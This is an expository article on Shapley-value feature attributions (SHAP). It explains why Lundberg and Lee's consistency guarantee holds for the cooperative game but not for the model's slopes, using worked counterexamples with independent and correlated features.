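# Strong Monotonicity and Shapley Attributions Based on Conditional Expectations

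## Shapley attributions and two meanings of strong monotonicity

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction for one input among that input's features. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score, an attribution assigns a number of points to each feature, such as income, age and existing debts. The applicant's record is the *explained input*, the input whose prediction is divided (some papers call it the explicand). Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns or spends together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

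Part of the case for SHAP is a guarantee that Lundberg and Lee call consistency and game theorists call strong monotonicity. Their theorem proves it for a cooperative game that SHAP builds from the model and the data. Readers often take it to mean that a feature's attribution never falls when the model itself comes to depend on that feature more, which can fail. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample. Much of the confusion comes from using the same name for the property proved for games and the property people want for models.

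### Coalitions, weights and a loan score

Let N be the set of features. A coalition is any subset S of N, and a *value function* v gives each coalition a number v(S): what the model's output is worth when only the features in S are known. The features together with v form a cooperative game, with the features as players. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in worth when i joins. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of these marginal contributions:

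φ_i(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the weights by letting the features arrive in a random order, with every order equally likely. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i, so the Shapley value of i is the average change in v when i arrives, over all orders. The weights are positive and add up to one. With two features, each weight is 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/3 for the coalition of the other two features, and 1/6 for each single feature.

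Take a loan score with two yes-or-no features. A steady job (x₁ = 1) is worth 2 points, savings (x₂ = 1) are worth 1 point, and having both adds 1 more point, so f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. We want to explain the score of an applicant with both, which is 4. Suppose for now that an unknown feature counts as 0. Then v(∅) = 0, v({job}) = 2, v({savings}) = 1 and v(N) = 4. The job adds 2 points if it is added first and 4 − 1 = 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Savings add 1 or 2 points, so their Shapley value is 1.5, and the two attributions sum to the score.

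### Three ways to leave a feature out

Counting an unknown feature as 0 was a choice that the Shapley formula does not require. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three choices that recur in the literature.

The *conditional Shapley attribution* uses the model's expected output given the features in S, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. On a table of data, this is the average prediction over the rows that match the explained input on every feature in S. *Baseline Shapley* sets the features outside S to their values in a fixed baseline input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}). *Random-baseline Shapley* draws the baseline from a background distribution D and averages the model's output, so v(S) = E_{x′∼D} f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}).

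To see how much these can differ, suppose that half the applicants have both a job and savings and the other half have neither. The applicant with both then gets the following attributions.

| Value function | v(∅) | v({job}) | v({savings}) | v(N) | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline, (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional expectation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
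| Random baselines | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In the conditional row, the expected score rises to 4 as soon as either feature is known, because every applicant with a job has savings and vice versa. The two features therefore get equal credit, although the model gives the job twice as many points. In the random-baseline row, the job gets more credit, but computing this row requires scoring applicants with a job and no savings, who do not exist in this population.

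When the features are statistically independent, the conditional and random-baseline value functions coincide, because knowing some features does not change the distribution of the others. Sundararajan and Najmi prove this as a lemma. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation and introduce independence as an optional assumption to simplify its computation. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose estimator, by default substitutes reference values for the missing features, as Sarpong and Commey note. Values labeled "SHAP" can therefore come from either value function, and the two functions differ when features are correlated.

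### The axioms

Authors usually defend an attribution method by listing properties, or axioms, that it satisfies. Sundararajan and Najmi state theirs for the model f and the explained input:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus a reference value. The reference value is f(x′) with a single baseline and the average prediction E[f(X)] in the other two cases.
- Dummy: an unused feature, meaning one whose value never changes the model's output, gets zero attribution.
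- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.
- Symmetry: if the model treats two features interchangeably, and the explained input and the baseline each have equal values in both, the two features get equal attributions.
- Affine scale invariance: a change of a feature's units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, alters no attribution as long as the model changes to match.
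- Demand monotonicity: if the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value in the explained input never lowers its attribution.

Demand monotonicity compares two explained inputs under one model. Strong monotonicity compares two models, or two games, at one explained input.

The first four of these have older versions in which the value function v takes the place of f. The game-theoretic version of Dummy, for instance, gives zero to a player whose marginal contributions are all zero, whether or not the model uses the corresponding feature. Shapley's original theorem shows that his value is the only one that satisfies those four properties of v. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish the model f from the set function v, and observe that with conditional expectations v also depends on the data distribution, so a property of f need not carry over to v. They add that the earlier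 theorems remain correct, since the axioms still hold for v, but that the axioms have no natural meaning for v, while people do care whether they hold for f.

### Young's theorem

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, gave a second characterization of the Shapley value, which requires neither linearity nor the dummy property. It relies on *game-level strong monotonicity*, which means that if a game changes so that a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the player's share should not fall. Formally, φ_i(v) ≥ φ_i(w) whenever v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every coalition S without i. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. He had in mind uses such as cost allocation, where the game changes over time.

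That the Shapley value has the property takes two lines. Subtract one Shapley formula from the other:

φ_i(v) − φ_i(w) = Σ over S of weight(S) · { [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] − [w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S)] }

Every weight is non-negative, and by assumption so is every expression in braces, so the sum is too.

The same argument shows that any rule that averages marginal contributions with fixed non-negative weights is strongly monotone, so strong monotonicity alone does not single out the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, is one such rule. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, it gives each feature 1/4. These shares add up to 3/4, but the prediction is 1, so the Banzhaf value is strongly monotone but not efficient.

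The hard half of the theorem is uniqueness. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a proof that can be illustrated with a single three-player example. The proof requires only marginality, the weaker axiom that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same share in both. Strong monotonicity implies marginality because it can be applied in both directions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) credits Young with observing that marginality is enough. In each of the three games below, a player alone earns nothing.

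| Game | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| w | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The aim is to find player 2's share in v. In z, all three players are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1. Player 3's marginal contributions in w match those in z (nothing alone, 2 to either other player, 1 to the pair), so player 3 also gets 1 in w. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in w, so they split the remaining 3 and get 1.5 each. Player 2's marginal contributions in v match those in w, so player 2 gets 1.5 in v, which is the Shapley value. Pintér shows that such a chain exists from every game to one with fully interchangeable players. The chain here uses symmetry twice, to split the 3 in z and the remaining 3 in w.

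### SHAP's consistency theorem and the quarrel over symmetry

Lundberg and Lee carried Young's result over to explanations. They describe a coalition by a binary vector z′, with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent, and write f_x(z′) for the model's output when only those features are available. Their theorem lists three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency under another name. Missingness gives zero to features that are absent from the explained input. Consistency is the following condition on two models f and f′, where z′∖i means z′ with feature i switched off:

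if f′_x(z′) − f′_x(z′∖i) ≥ f_x(z′) − f_x(z′∖i) for all z′, then φ_i(f′, x) ≥ φ_i(f, x).

According to the theorem, only the Shapley values satisfy all three. Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry, the remaining axiom in Young's list, because they believed they had shown it to be redundant.

The symmetry axiom is not redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute the claim that it is with the product x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is independently 1 with a small probability ε and otherwise 0. Their rule adds the features in a fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution. The expected output rises from ε³ to ε², then to ε, then to 1, so the third feature gets almost all the credit, whereas the Shapley value would split it equally. The fixed-order rule still satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external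 information* traces the mistaken claim to an unstated assumption in the proof that the names of features do not matter. They can matter to someone who wants prior knowledge about the features to influence the explanation.

Van Batenburg (2025) has since checked the proofs line by line in a University of Amsterdam bachelor thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. He builds a similar fixed-order rule and applies it to two interchangeable features that are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. The rule assigns them 2 and 1. He locates the false step just before the proof's ninth equation, where swapping two features gives the required result only if symmetry already holds. He also finds that the printed formula is wrong when some features are missing. In his test case, one of three features is missing, and the formula distributes only 1 of the 2 units it should.

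If symmetry is put back and also applies to missing features, no method can satisfy it together with local accuracy and missingness, because a present feature could be interchangeable with a missing one and would then have to get zero too. Van Batenburg therefore restricts both symmetry and consistency to the features that are present, corrects the weights, and proves the theorem in that form.

The omission still appears in work published after it was refuted. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) states that efficiency and strong monotonicity alone determine the Shapley value, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) repeat Lundberg and Lee's theorem in its original form. The dispute matters little for monotonicity, because it concerns whether other rules also satisfy consistency. The Shapley value satisfies it either way, by the two-line argument.

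### What the consistency condition is about

Lundberg and Lee also state the formula in words. When a new version of the model gives an input at least as large a contribution as before, whatever the other inputs are, the input must not get a lower attribution. A reader who thinks of a model as a function with slopes will take this to mean that a coefficient increases. However, the formula's condition is on f_x, not on f. For SHAP values, f_x(z′) is the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], so f_x is the value function v in different notation, and the condition does not involve derivatives of f.

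Van Batenburg subtracts f_x(∅) from f_x to get a game and proves that an explanation method satisfies his restricted consistency if and only if the corresponding rule for games satisfies Young's strong monotonicity. The proof's one requirement is that the method depend only on the game, which consistency ensures.

Checking the condition requires the two models' expected outputs for every coalition. These depend on the data distribution and the input being explained, so inspecting the models alone is not enough. The same pair of models can satisfy the condition for one applicant but not another, or on last year's data but not this year's. When the condition fails, the theorem does not constrain the attributions, and either model may give the larger one.

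### Strong monotonicity for the model

Sundararajan and Najmi wrote down the property that the plain-words reading suggests. *Model-level strong monotonicity* compares two models f₁ and f₂ on the same domain. If

∂f₂/∂x_i ≥ ∂f₁/∂x_i ≥ 0 at every point of the domain,

then the attribution of feature i must be at least as large in magnitude for f₂ as for f₁. Their illustration is a pair of linear models that differ in a single coefficient, small and positive in f₁, large and positive in f₂. It seems reasonable that the feature with the raised coefficient should get an attribution of greater magnitude.

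The axiom compares magnitudes because attributions have signs. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as w_i(x_i − E[X_i]), the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If an applicant's income is 2 units below average, its attribution is −2 with a coefficient of 1 and −6 with a coefficient of 3. With the larger coefficient, the model depends more on income and income counts more heavily against this applicant, as an explanation should show. Under a rule that compared signed values, this would be a violation, since −6 is less than −2. Both slopes must be non-negative for a related reason. A slope of −1 is larger than a slope of −5, but the feature with slope −1 matters less.

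Sundararajan and Najmi describe their axiom as a slight generalization of one that Young stated for cost sharing. In a cost-sharing problem, as they define it, the baseline is zero, no feature of the explained input is negative, and the cost never falls as a feature rises. Under those conditions a feature's marginal contributions cannot be negative, so its Shapley share equals the share's absolute value. Explanations of predictions have no such guarantee, since an applicant can be below the reference value in one feature and above it in another.

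The income example satisfies both kinds of strong monotonicity, even though income's marginal contributions fall from −2 to −6 as its slope steepens. Because the contributions fall, the game-level property requires that income's signed attribution not rise. Because the slope is steeper, the model-level property requires that the attribution's magnitude not shrink. The steeper slope lowers the contributions only because they are negative. Comparing magnitudes excludes such cases, so any remaining violations need another explanation.

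### Proofs of consistency since 2025

New methods still claim consistency based on the game-level argument. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's Shapley weights by an estimate of its share of the causal effect on the outcome, and proves that the resulting attributions are consistent. The theorem adopts Lundberg and Lee's condition on f_x. Its proof is the two-line argument with the causal share as an extra factor, and it works because that factor is non-negative and stays fixed when the model changes. But Ng and colleagues' verbal description of consistency refers to a model having a larger change in prediction when a feature is removed, which again sounds like a statement about the model.

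The proof also covers less than Ng and colleagues say it does. Causal SHAP finally rescales its values to sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. They write that the theorem plainly extends to the rescaled values, but a small calculation contradicts this. With two causally unconnected features of mean zero, the input (1, 1), and causal shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the model x₁ + 2x₂ has unscaled values of 0.9 and 0.2. Rescaling them to sum to 3 gives the first feature about 2.45. For x₁ + x₂, the unscaled values are 0.9 and 0.1, and rescaling them to sum to 2 gives the first feature 1.8. Its marginal contributions are 1 in both games, so consistency forbids this drop. The rescaling makes each feature's value depend on the other features' contributions, which the two-line proof does not account for.

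Sarpong and Commey word the axiom more carefully, in terms of a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition. They state the uniqueness theorem for a value function fixed in advance, and note that the choice of value function remains open and has consequences. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) likewise derives SHAP's consistency from the strong monotonicity of the Shapley value as a rule for games. These statements are correct, but they do not address the slopes of f. Mucsányi and colleagues explain the property in a footnote: if a function values a feature highly, the Shapley value will reflect this. This is harmless in their set-up because they treat the model as a function of which features are on or off, so the model and the game are the same. But it can mislead for a model of incomes and ages whose game consists of averages over other people's records.

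Two steps lead from "the model depends more on feature i" to "feature i gets more credit". The second, from larger marginal contributions to a larger Shapley value, is Young's property and always holds. The first leads from a steeper f to larger marginal contributions, and neither Young's theorem nor Lundberg and Lee's covers it. Under the conditional value function, feature i's marginal contribution to S is

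E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i] − E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the difference between two averages of the model's output. Changing f changes both averages. If the features are correlated, learning x_i also shifts what one expects of the remaining features, and the model's response to those features then enters the contribution of i. When, then, does a larger effect in the model fail to become a larger contribution in the game?

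## Independent features: a steeper model gives a feature less credit

This can happen even when the features are independent of one another. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features. Feature x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, feature y is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and knowing one gives no information about the other. The two models are

f₁(x, y) = √x + y

f₂(x, y) = x + y

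on the domain x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1. In the x direction, f₁ has slope 1/(2√x), which is never more than 1/2 on this domain, and f₂ has slope 1. Since f₂ is at least twice as steep everywhere, model-level strong monotonicity requires the attribution of x to be at least as large in magnitude for f₂ as for f₁. At the explained input (2, 2), it falls from about 0.032 to 0.

### The √x example

The conditional value function gives these worths at (2, 2):

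| Model | v(∅) | v({x}) | v({y}) | v(N) | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = √x + y | 2.882 | 2.914 | 3.382 | 3.414 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| f₂ = x + y | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under f₁, the average of √x over its three values is (1 + √2 + √3)/3 ≈ 1.382. Learning that x = 2 replaces this average with √2 ≈ 1.414, whether or not y is already known, so both marginal contributions of x equal (2√2 − 1 − √3)/3 ≈ 0.032. Under f₂, learning that x = 2 replaces an average of 2 with the value 2, so x contributes nothing.

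SHAP's consistency theorem holds here. The marginal contributions of x are smaller in the game built from f₂, so by game-level strong monotonicity, x cannot receive a larger attribution there. A steeper model does not necessarily give a feature larger marginal contributions.

The same calculation for the other two values of x gives no violation. The value of y does not affect these attributions, because both models just add it.

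| Explained value of x | Attribution under f₁ | Attribution under f₂ | Change in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.382 | −1 | grows |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0 | shrinks |
| 3 | 0.350 | 1 | grows |

Each model's three attributions add up to zero, because each is the model's output minus the average of its three outputs. The attribution must therefore cross zero between the lowest and highest values of x. It crosses at x ≈ 1.91 under f₁, where √x equals its average, and at x = 2 under f₂, so the input x = 2 has a positive attribution under f₁ and an attribution of zero under f₂. If we extend the formula to values of x between the three in the data, the violation occurs from about 1.98 to about 2.05, a narrow band of inputs in this example.

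Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the drop occurs because the change of model affects the function more strongly at the points of the background distribution than at the explained input. The prediction at (2, 2) rises by 0.586, from 3.414 to 4, while the average prediction rises by 0.618, from 2.882 to 3.5. The attribution of x falls by the difference, 0.032. Rewriting the conditional attribution as an average of comparisons with single baselines helps show when this can happen in general.

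### Comparing with one baseline at a time

The rewriting takes two steps. The first is the equality, already mentioned, of conditional and random-baseline attributions under independence. The random-baseline value function averages the model's output only over the features outside S, and with independent features, conditioning on X_S = x_S does not change their distribution. Hence

E[f(x_S; X_{N∖S})] = E[f(x_S; X_{N∖S}) | X_S = x_S] = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

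The two value functions agree on every coalition, so their Shapley values agree too.

Sarpong and Commey also state the converse, that the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. This is true if it means agreement for every model. For a model that outputs 1 when the features outside S fall in a given set and 0 otherwise, agreement means that conditioning on the features in S never changes the probability of that set. If this holds for every S and every such set, the features are independent. Agreement for a particular model may require less. For a linear model, it is enough that knowing some features never changes the expected values of the others.

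The second step is to take the average outside the Shapley formula. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that the attributions for a whole distribution of reference inputs are the average of the attributions for each reference separately. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the worths v(S), and the weights do not depend on the baseline. Averaging the games and then applying the formula therefore gives the same result as applying the formula to each game and then averaging. Writing bs_i(x, x′, f) for the baseline Shapley value of feature i with baseline x′, we get

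φ_i(f) = E_{x′}[ bs_i(x, x′, f) ].

Averaging over baselines is different from using an average baseline. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves the same averaging result and applies it to DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. DeepSHAP was originally described with a single baseline, the expected input. In the √x example, a single baseline at the average x = 2 would give x zero credit under both models. Averaging over the three possible baselines gives the following.

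| Baseline value of x | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.414 | 0 | −0.318 | 0.032 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

For every baseline, the attribution is at least as large in magnitude under f₂ as under f₁, but the average attribution is lower under f₂. The prediction is higher at x = 2 than at x = 1, and f₂ increases this gain by 0.586. The prediction is lower at x = 2 than at x = 3, and f₂ increases this loss by 0.682. The average falls because the loss grows by more than the gain.

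### Baselines below and above the explained value

The same thing happens in any model that never decreases in feature i. Consider one order of adding the features. It traces a path from the baseline to the explained input that changes one feature at a time, and feature i moves only once, from x′_i to x_i. Its marginal contribution is the integral of the model's slope over that move:

f(x_i; x_S; x′_rest) − f(x′_i; x_S; x′_rest) = ∫ from x′_i to x_i of ∂f/∂x_i (t; x_S; x′_rest) dt,

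where S contains the features already added and "rest" the features still at their baseline values. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes random-baseline Shapley values in this way, as an average of gradient integrals over all n! orders of n features.

When the slope is non-negative, the integral is non-negative if the baseline value x′_i is below x_i and non-positive if it is above. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) derives the result for inputs above the baseline from demand monotonicity. A feature at its baseline value has zero attribution, and raising the feature cannot lower that attribution.

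We can therefore split the attribution into two parts,

φ_i(f) = A(f) − B(f),

where A(f) collects the contributions from baselines below x_i, B(f) collects the size of those from baselines above x_i, and neither is negative. Baselines exactly at x_i contribute nothing. If f₂ is at least as steep as f₁ in feature i everywhere, every integral is at least as large in magnitude for f₂, so

A(f₂) ≥ A(f₁) and B(f₂) ≥ B(f₁).

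These inequalities do not determine how the difference A − B changes. In the √x example, A rises from 0.138 to 0.333 and B rises from 0.106 to 0.333, so A − B falls.

The split also explains why independence guarantees some axioms but not strong monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that Dummy, Linearity and demand monotonicity hold for each baseline and survive averaging, so the conditional attribution satisfies them when the features are independent. Demand monotonicity, for example, compares signed attributions, and if one attribution is at least as large as another for every baseline, its average is too. Strong monotonicity compares magnitudes, and averaging preserves their order only if the signs agree.

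Merrick and Taly found heavy cancellation between attributions from different references on real data. They trained boosted decision trees to predict hourly bicycle rentals from five features, and explained one prediction of 210 rentals. With references from the data distribution, the hour of the day got an average attribution of only 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of the five features in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single reference. A feature can therefore matter a great deal in most comparisons and still have an average attribution near zero. The example doesn't violate strong monotonicity, because it involves only one model. Rentals also need not rise steadily with the hour, so slopes of both signs may have added to the cancellation. Merrick and Taly advise checking the variance and interquartile range of the single-reference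 attributions before relying on the average.

For a monotone feature, reporting A and B separately would serve a similar purpose. Both parts and their sum respond to a steeper model as the axiom requires. But the sum cannot replace the attribution, because it is not efficient. In the √x example, it gives x a credit of 0.667 under f₂, while the prediction differs from the average prediction by only 0.5.

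### When the data rule out a violation

The split leads to an exact condition. Suppose the features are independent. Then strong monotonicity holds for feature i at the explained input x, for every pair of models, if and only if

P(X_i < x_i) = 0 or P(X_i > x_i) = 0.

In other words, the background distribution must not put weight on both sides of x_i.

One direction follows immediately. If there is no weight above x_i, B is zero for every model, so the attribution equals A, which cannot shrink when the model gets steeper. If there is no weight below x_i, the attribution equals −B, whose magnitude cannot shrink either.

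For the other direction, suppose there is weight on both sides. We need one pair of models that violates the axiom. Write t for the value of feature i, and let the milder model rise only below x_i:

f₁ = min(t, x_i).

The steeper model adds a term that rises only above x_i:

f₂ = min(t, x_i) + k · max(t − x_i, 0), with k > 0.

Let L be the average amount by which the background values fall short of x_i, E[max(x_i − X_i, 0)], and let U be the average amount by which they exceed it, E[max(X_i − x_i, 0)]. Both are positive because the background distribution has weight on both sides of x_i, and we assume both are finite. Feature i is the only one either model uses, so its attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction. The attribution is L for f₁ and L − kU for f₂. With k = L/U, it falls from L to zero, although f₂ is at least as steep everywhere. Any k between 0 and 2L/U produces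 a violation.

Both models have a kink at x_i, where the slope is undefined. Replacing the two pieces with −max(x_i − t, 0)² and k · max(t − x_i, 0)² removes the kink, and the argument still holds with L and U as averages of squares.

The credit can drop by much more than in the √x example. Let x be an applicant's income level, again 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and suppose a bank gives one point per level up to level 2 and nothing beyond. The model is min(x, 2) and the average score is 5/3, so an applicant at level 2, who scores 2, gets a credit of 1/3 for income. If the bank removes the cap, the model becomes x. The applicant still scores 2, but the average rises to 2 because applicants at level 3 now score 3, so the credit for income drops to zero.

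If k is larger than 2L/U, the attribution becomes negative and its magnitude exceeds L, so the axiom holds even though the credit has changed sign. For example, if the bank gives 4 points for each level above 2, an applicant at level 2 still scores 2, but the average rises to 3 and income's attribution falls from 1/3 to −1. A drop to zero would violate the axiom, but this larger drop satisfies it because the axiom depends only on magnitudes.

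### Is the attribution wrong?

One can defend the drop to zero. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley attributions can be read as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" Once the cap is removed, the applicant at level 2 has exactly the average score, so there is no difference for income to account for.

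The attribution becomes misleading when someone takes it as a measure of how much the model relies on income. The uncapped model relies on income more, but anyone who compared the two explanations would conclude that it relies on income less. The axiom concerns this second use, and Sundararajan and Najmi warn, based on their example, that strengthening a variable's influence can lower its attribution.

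Kumar and colleagues give an example of the opposite mismatch. Their model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with one normally distributed feature of mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the feature gets an attribution of 2. The curve peaks at x = 1, however, so its slope there is zero. In the √x example, f₂ has a slope of 1 at the explained input and the attribution is zero. An attribution measures how the prediction differs from the background, and that difference can be large or small at any slope.

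### Which inputs are safe

A yes-or-no feature always satisfies the one-sided condition. If its value in the explained input is 1, no background value is higher, and if it is 0, none is lower. So when features are independent, no pair of models can violate strong monotonicity for a two-valued feature, provided the explained input has one of the two values. The same holds for any feature at its lowest or highest background value. This is why strong monotonicity held at x = 1 and x = 3 in the √x example, and why it could not have failed for y. A single fixed baseline also satisfies the condition, because one point cannot lie on both sides of x_i.

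Every value between a feature's lowest and highest is unsafe, meaning that some pair of models violates the axiom there, though most pairs may still satisfy it. On a five-step rating scale, the three middle values are unsafe. For a normally distributed feature, every value is unsafe because there is always some probability of both lower and higher values.

A model may encode a categorical feature, such as region, with one yes-or-no indicator column per region. Each column is two-valued, but the columns are not independent, because an applicant who lives in one region does not live in the others. The guarantee therefore does not extend to their conditional attributions. It still holds for their random-baseline attributions, because the argument with A and B works for any background distribution, correlated or not. Independence was needed only to make the conditional attributions equal the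 random-baseline ones.

Two-valued features can still get attributions that look wrong for other reasons. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, present a model with two features that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on feature 2. At the explained input (1, 1), fixing feature 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction, and Létoffé and colleagues call it the only relevant feature. But feature 1 gets an attribution of 0, while feature 2 gets 0.25.

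The marginal contributions of feature 1 are 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 when it comes first and 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 when it comes second, so they cancel. This does not contradict the guarantee for two-valued features, because strong monotonicity covers only models with non-negative slopes and this model is not monotone in feature 1. Raising feature 1 from 0 to 1 increases the output by 3/2 if feature 2 is 0 but lowers it by 1/2 if feature 2 is 1. Here the cancellation comes from the model and occurs even though all the baselines that matter lie on the same side.

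Symmetry can also fail for two-valued features. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model x + y, where x and y are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is p for x and q for y. At the input (2, 2), x gets 1 − p and y gets 1 − q. If p and q differ, the feature with the rarer value gets more credit, even though the model is symmetric in x and y.

Someone who can choose the background could deliberately make it one-sided. Merrick and Taly argue that the choice of references should depend on the question being asked. In one example, they compared a high-income applicant rejected by a loan model first with all applications and then only with accepted ones. The average attributions of credit score and income rose from 0.00 to 0.02, and that of the debt-to-income ratio rose from 0.00 to 0.03. Choosing references this way guarantees strong monotonicity for a feature only if all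 the reference values lie on the same side of the applicant's value, which may not be true of accepted applicants. This condition is harder to meet for all features at once, because each added feature rules out more references.

### When the change of model rules out a violation

If the background has weight on both sides, a violation is still impossible for certain changes of model. The simplest is a proportional change. Suppose that for some constant c ≥ 1,

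∂f₂/∂x_i = c · ∂f₁/∂x_i at every point of the domain.

Then the difference g = f₂ − c·f₁ has slope zero in feature i, so its value depends only on the other features. By linearity,

φ_i(f₂) = c · φ_i(f₁) + φ_i(g).

Feature i is unused in g, and an unused feature gets zero attribution under independence, so φ_i(f₂) = c · φ_i(f₁). The attribution keeps its sign and grows by a factor of c for every explained input and every independent background. The argument doesn't restrict how f₂ depends on the other features when x_i is fixed.

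All pairs of linear models in which feature i has a positive coefficient are of this kind, including the earlier example of a below-average income, where tripling the coefficient took the attribution from −2 to −6. A feature at its average value gets zero whatever its coefficient, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with a person of average height and weight. An attribution that stays at zero does not violate the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi motivate strong monotonicity with a pair of linear models, one of which has a larger coefficient. Such a pair cannot violate the axiom as long as the features are independent, so their counterexample needed a curved model.

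The change does not have to be exactly proportional. Suppose that feature i has a positive attribution under f₁. If f₂ is at least c times as steep as f₁ below x_i and at most c times as steep above it, again with c ≥ 1, then A grows by at least the factor c and B by at most c. It follows that

φ_i(f₂) = A(f₂) − B(f₂) ≥ c · [A(f₁) − B(f₁)] = c · φ_i(f₁),

and there is no violation. If the attribution under f₁ is negative, the same argument works with "at least" and "at most" exchanged.

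In the √x example, the ratio of the two slopes is 2√x, which increases with x. This is the wrong order for a positive attribution, because the change steepens the model more above x = 2 than below it. Removing the cap on income is the extreme case, since it changes nothing below the applicant's level and adds a slope above it. In practice, when a retrained model has become relatively steeper at high values of a feature, the inputs to watch are those where the feature's effect is a little above its average.

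The proof for proportional changes uses independence only once, to conclude that φ_i(g) is zero because g does not use feature i. With correlated features, the conditional attribution of an unused feature can be nonzero, and then even two linear models may violate the axiom.

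## Correlated features: credit for a feature the model does not use

Giving credit to a feature the model does not use violates the Dummy axiom by definition. It also violates model-level strong monotonicity, as we can see by comparing the model with the zero model, which outputs 0 for every input.

### From strong monotonicity to Dummy

Let f be a model that ignores feature i. Its slope in x_i is zero everywhere, and so is the slope of the zero model. The axiom's condition therefore holds with f as the milder model and the zero model as the steeper one, because "steeper" includes "equally steep". Strong monotonicity then requires

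|φ_i(zero model)| ≥ |φ_i(f)|.

Every coalition has value zero in the zero model, so the left side is zero for every Shapley attribution. Therefore φ_i(f) = 0, as Dummy requires.

The proof applies to any method that gives the zero model zero attributions, even if the method lacks efficiency, linearity or symmetry. Every published example in which such a method credits an unused feature is therefore also a counterexample to strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity can fail even when unused features get no credit, as in the √x example, where the features are independent and so Dummy holds.

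The violation also occurs when the second model is strictly steeper than f in x_i at every point, so it is not a technicality of comparing two equally flat models. Suppose δ·x_i replaces the zero model, where δ is a small positive number. By linearity, feature i's attribution for this model is δ times its attribution for the model x_i. This shrinks towards zero with δ, so for small enough δ it is below feature i's attribution for f.

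### Two features that usually agree

Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, with P(1,1) = P(0,0) = 0.4 and P(1,0) = P(0,1) = 0.1, so they agree for 80% of the population. We explain the input (1, 1) under two models, f₁ = y and f₂ = 0.1x.

| Model | v(∅) | v({x}) | v({y}) | v(N) | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| f₂ = 0.1x | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

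Under f₁, learning that x = 1 raises the probability that y = 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, so x adds 0.3 if it comes first. If x comes second, it adds nothing, because y already determines the output. The average is 0.15. Under f₂, x adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, for an average of 0.035. So x gets more than four times as much credit under f₁, which does not use x, as under f₂, which uses only x.

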